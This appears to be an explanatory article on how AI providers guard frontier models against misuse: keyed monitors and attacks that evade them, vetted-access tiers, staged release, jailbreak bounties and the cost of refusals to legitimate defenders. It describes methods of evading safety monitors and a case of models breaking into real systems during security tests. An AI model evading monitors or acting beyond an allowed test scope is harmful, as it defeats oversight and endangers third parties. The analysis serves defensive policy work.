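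The comparison of informed attacks makes the keyed monitor look better than it is. The uninformed attack evaded this monitor 68 percent of the time. The informed attack modified it by practising against the wrong key, which made it much less successful, so a sensible attacker would use the uninformed attack instead. An attacker who used the best tested attack against each monitor would evade the keyed one 68 percent of the time and the others 88 to 93 percent. The keyed monitor is still clearly better, but it comes nowhere near halving the evasion rate.

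The test was also easier for the two downloadable monitors than a real attack could be, because the attackers practised on a smaller model related to Qwen3Guard. A real attacker could download and practise on an exact copy of the monitor he faced, and might then evade it almost every time.

Even against uninformed attacks, the keyed monitor missed between a third and two thirds of harmful responses. Some of the missed responses expressed the harm indirectly, for instance as a story, or contained only a little harmful text. The key makes the monitor harder to predict, but like other monitors, it may miss misuse that its training examples don't cover.

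### Larger models and leaked keys

The monitor's overall accuracy against uninformed attacks was similar on three other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. It was tested against informed attackers only when protecting the 7-billion-parameter model. Leading commercial models are probably far larger, so it is unclear how well the results would apply to them. Fine-tuning also lowered the small model's scores on coding and mathematics tests by roughly one to two percentage points, which a company selling a coding assistant might not accept.

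The key matters most when the attacker can get the underlying model. If the provider keeps the weights private, the attacker has to practise on a different model and hope the attack carries over. Aremu and colleagues simulated this with a model from another developer. Between 12 and 32 percent of the attacks still drew a harmful answer from the target when there was no monitor, and between 0.2 and 13 percent drew one that went unflagged when the keyed monitor was in place.

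The experiments didn't include a leaked key, but an attacker who had the key could probably practise against the real monitor, as he can with a public one. The provider might not notice, since successful attacks would raise no alerts. If it did notice, it would have to choose a new key, fine-tune the model again and set a new threshold. Fine-tuning the small model took about four hours on one graphics processor, and a leading model would need far more computing power.

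Aremu and colleagues also assume that the attacker never learns whether the monitor flagged him. He can learn this if the provider immediately blocks each flagged response or bans the account, and they make no claim about how well the monitor would work in that case. The provider could delay acting, but the harm may be complete by then. A keyed monitor therefore seems better suited to offline monitoring than to real-time blocking.

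### The same model with and without safeguards

A provider can avoid having to recognise misuse by withholding a dangerous ability from most people. Anthropic does something close to this with Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers look for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and blocked requests go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic used to block a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, but it is no longer certain that this is enough, partly because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research. At Fable's launch, it redirected most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus. To enforce this rule, a classifier only has to recognise the subject of a request, which is much easier than recognising a bad purpose. The rule would probably have redirected most of the toxin researchers' work without anyone deciding what the toxins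 were for.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards redirected requests in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions. The rate may vary widely between users, since a virologist might trigger the safeguards far more often than a novelist, who might never trigger them.

How much redirecting an attacker to Opus helps depends on how much worse Opus is at the task. It achieves little if Opus can do what the attacker wants, as it could with the software flaws in Amazon's report, but it may achieve a lot on harder tasks. When Anthropic tested Fable on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks with the classifiers blocking responses, Fable made no progress. Those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers.

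Such attempts are a serious problem because Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the restricted one, are the same underlying model. Someone who completely defeated Fable's safeguards would get the abilities that Anthropic reserves for its partners, without applying. Checking the partners' identities does nothing to prevent this, so the restriction is only as strong as Fable's safeguards.

### Vetted access

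OpenAI makes a similar distinction with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its own risk framework. The public version can review code and repair flaws, but OpenAI says it will refuse requests for proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows a flaw can be used to break into a system. Defenders write these exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, and attackers can use the same code in real attacks.

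Approved defenders can get more help through the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4 percent of the proof-of-concept tasks with its normal safeguards and 92 percent with access to Daybreak Blue, the programme's first tier. The completion rate for simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent.

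With Blue access, Astra still completed only 3.5 percent of a set of more advanced requests, which include getting around login checks. For those requests, OpenAI has a second tier, Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that one of these models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent of the same type of request.

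Applicants to either tier must verify their identity and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI restricts what they may use the models for and monitors their accounts. Full access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities went first to a small group of testers. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations.

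OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals that it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. When they are on, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI needs some reason to suspect the account, but it doesn't need to have seen the jailbreak the user might try next.

A partner can pass vetting for honesty and still be careless. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an environment set up by an outside evaluator, and somebody had left internet access open by mistake. These were accidents, but a criminal could also exploit a partner that sets up its systems badly.

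Anthropic has since asked the organisations that run such tests to isolate the model from the internet by default, state which targets it may attack, and monitor it in real time. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for Mythos partners, who had been using a model without cyber safeguards since June.

### Release in stages

A provider can give a new model to a few organisations first and to the public later. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to about 50 partners in April 2026. In June it announced it was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable, the first public model of this class, the same month.

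Between April and June, an outsider with a perfect jailbreak for Mythos Preview could use it only by getting into a partner's account. Restricting access this way protects better than releasing a safeguarded public version, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards working. It also gave Anthropic two months to build the safeguards for Fable.

Staged release can let defenders use a model to find and repair flaws in important software before everyone has access to it. Once a flaw is public, they don't have much time. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in Windows. A company that takes a month to install updates could be exposed for nearly all of that month if an attacker had the same model.

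The provider learns little about misuse from the first stage, though. Banks and security companies mostly use the model for their own work, so two months without detected misuse among 50 partners doesn't show that the safeguards will withstand thousands of criminals. The head start also ends when the provider releases the model more widely, or when a competitor releases one as good.

### Finding examples before attackers do

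Red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, let a provider find and patch flaws before criminals use them. OpenAI reran known jailbreaks against Astra and found that no material weakness had returned. It also searched automatically for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and changed its defences in response.

One measured part of this search took an estimated 200,000 hours on a standard graphics processor, or about 23 years on a single chip. The system card's estimate covers only the computing for the model under attack, so the real effort was larger. OpenAI's testers could also see the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, so they could find weaknesses more easily than an outsider could.

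Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. In one outside partner's tests, Fable complied with no harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, even when they used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. IT Brief UK reports that testing before the launch ran for thousands of hours, including work by the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. Three days after the launch, the government ordered the suspension over the narrower bypass that Amazon researchers had found.

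These results are consistent, because nobody had claimed that narrow jailbreaks were impossible, but they show how much can remain after a search for universal ones. The UK AI Security Institute had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, which suggests that the bounty hunters had missed some weaknesses in their 1,000 hours of testing.

The formula for clean samples shows roughly what those hours can establish. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, 1,000 hours without one is consistent with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. At that upper rate, equally skilled attackers who spent 10,000 hours in total might find 30. Assuming a steady rate is optimistic, because attackers may try methods that the testers never considered. Some people who find a jailbreak may also prefer to keep it or sell it to a criminal rather than report it.

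OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by keeping one of its attacking models out of Astra's training. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from this model, so Astra can't pass them just by having learned that attacker's methods. This is a much fairer test than reusing the training attacks, but OpenAI still chose both attackers, and a criminal may think of an attack that neither would produce.

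Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Even a defence it built in advance therefore relies partly on noticing misuse later.

### Who pays for the restrictions

These restrictions first burden people doing legitimate work. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. It warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks.

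Access programmes help only the people they admit. Anthropic planned to begin its biology programme with a small number of researchers, who would get Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Keeping the cyber safeguards on is sensible, because somebody who stole a virologist's account would not also get a hacking tool. But biologists outside the programme would still get Opus instead of Fable for most questions, even if their work was harmless.

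Suppose 10,000 honest researchers and 20 criminals apply to such a programme. If the checks turn away one honest applicant in ten and nine criminals in ten, the provider excludes 1,000 researchers and still admits two criminals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 1,000 researchers would have discovered and what the other 18 criminals would have done. A hospital may also be easier to attack if its security team can't test its systems, so excluding honest applicants can increase the harm the programme is meant to prevent.

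The people the checks exclude may not be the ones most likely to cause harm. A well-known company can show contracts and a security department, while an independent researcher may have only a record of useful bug reports. Checks can also exclude people by nationality. After the Fable suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. Such controls might satisfy an export order, but they could exclude foreign researchers, most of whom are not criminals, while admitting American criminals.

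Identity checks also reduce privacy, because a provider that has verified a researcher can connect their legal name to any prompts it has stored. Forrester warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become closely related. This could deter someone who investigates government spyware, even though these programmes exist to support such defensive work. Secret monitors reduce privacy too, and Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that such a monitor could enforce rules that users would dispute if they knew about them.

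Someone with a convincing forged passport might pass the checks and get more help than the public version gives. It may be easier to use an account that has already passed. An approved researcher could lend their account to a friend, sell access to it or have it stolen, and the earlier checks would still look valid.

The risk of misuse grows with the number of accounts in a vetted-access programme. By April 2026, OpenAI was expanding vetted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. If each account has a one in 1,000 chance per year of ending up with someone who would misuse it, a programme with 50 accounts has about a 5 percent chance of at least one case in a year, and a programme with 5,000 accounts would have about five cases on average.

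Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. A thief who has only the password can't get in, but the owner can still log in for somebody else.

The threats OpenAI plans for include compromised trusted identities and work outside an approved scope, and it continues to monitor trusted accounts. These accounts are harder to monitor than the public's. A request for an exploit is unusual from a member of the public, but an approved security researcher may make one every day, so a thief using that researcher's account could do the same without standing out.
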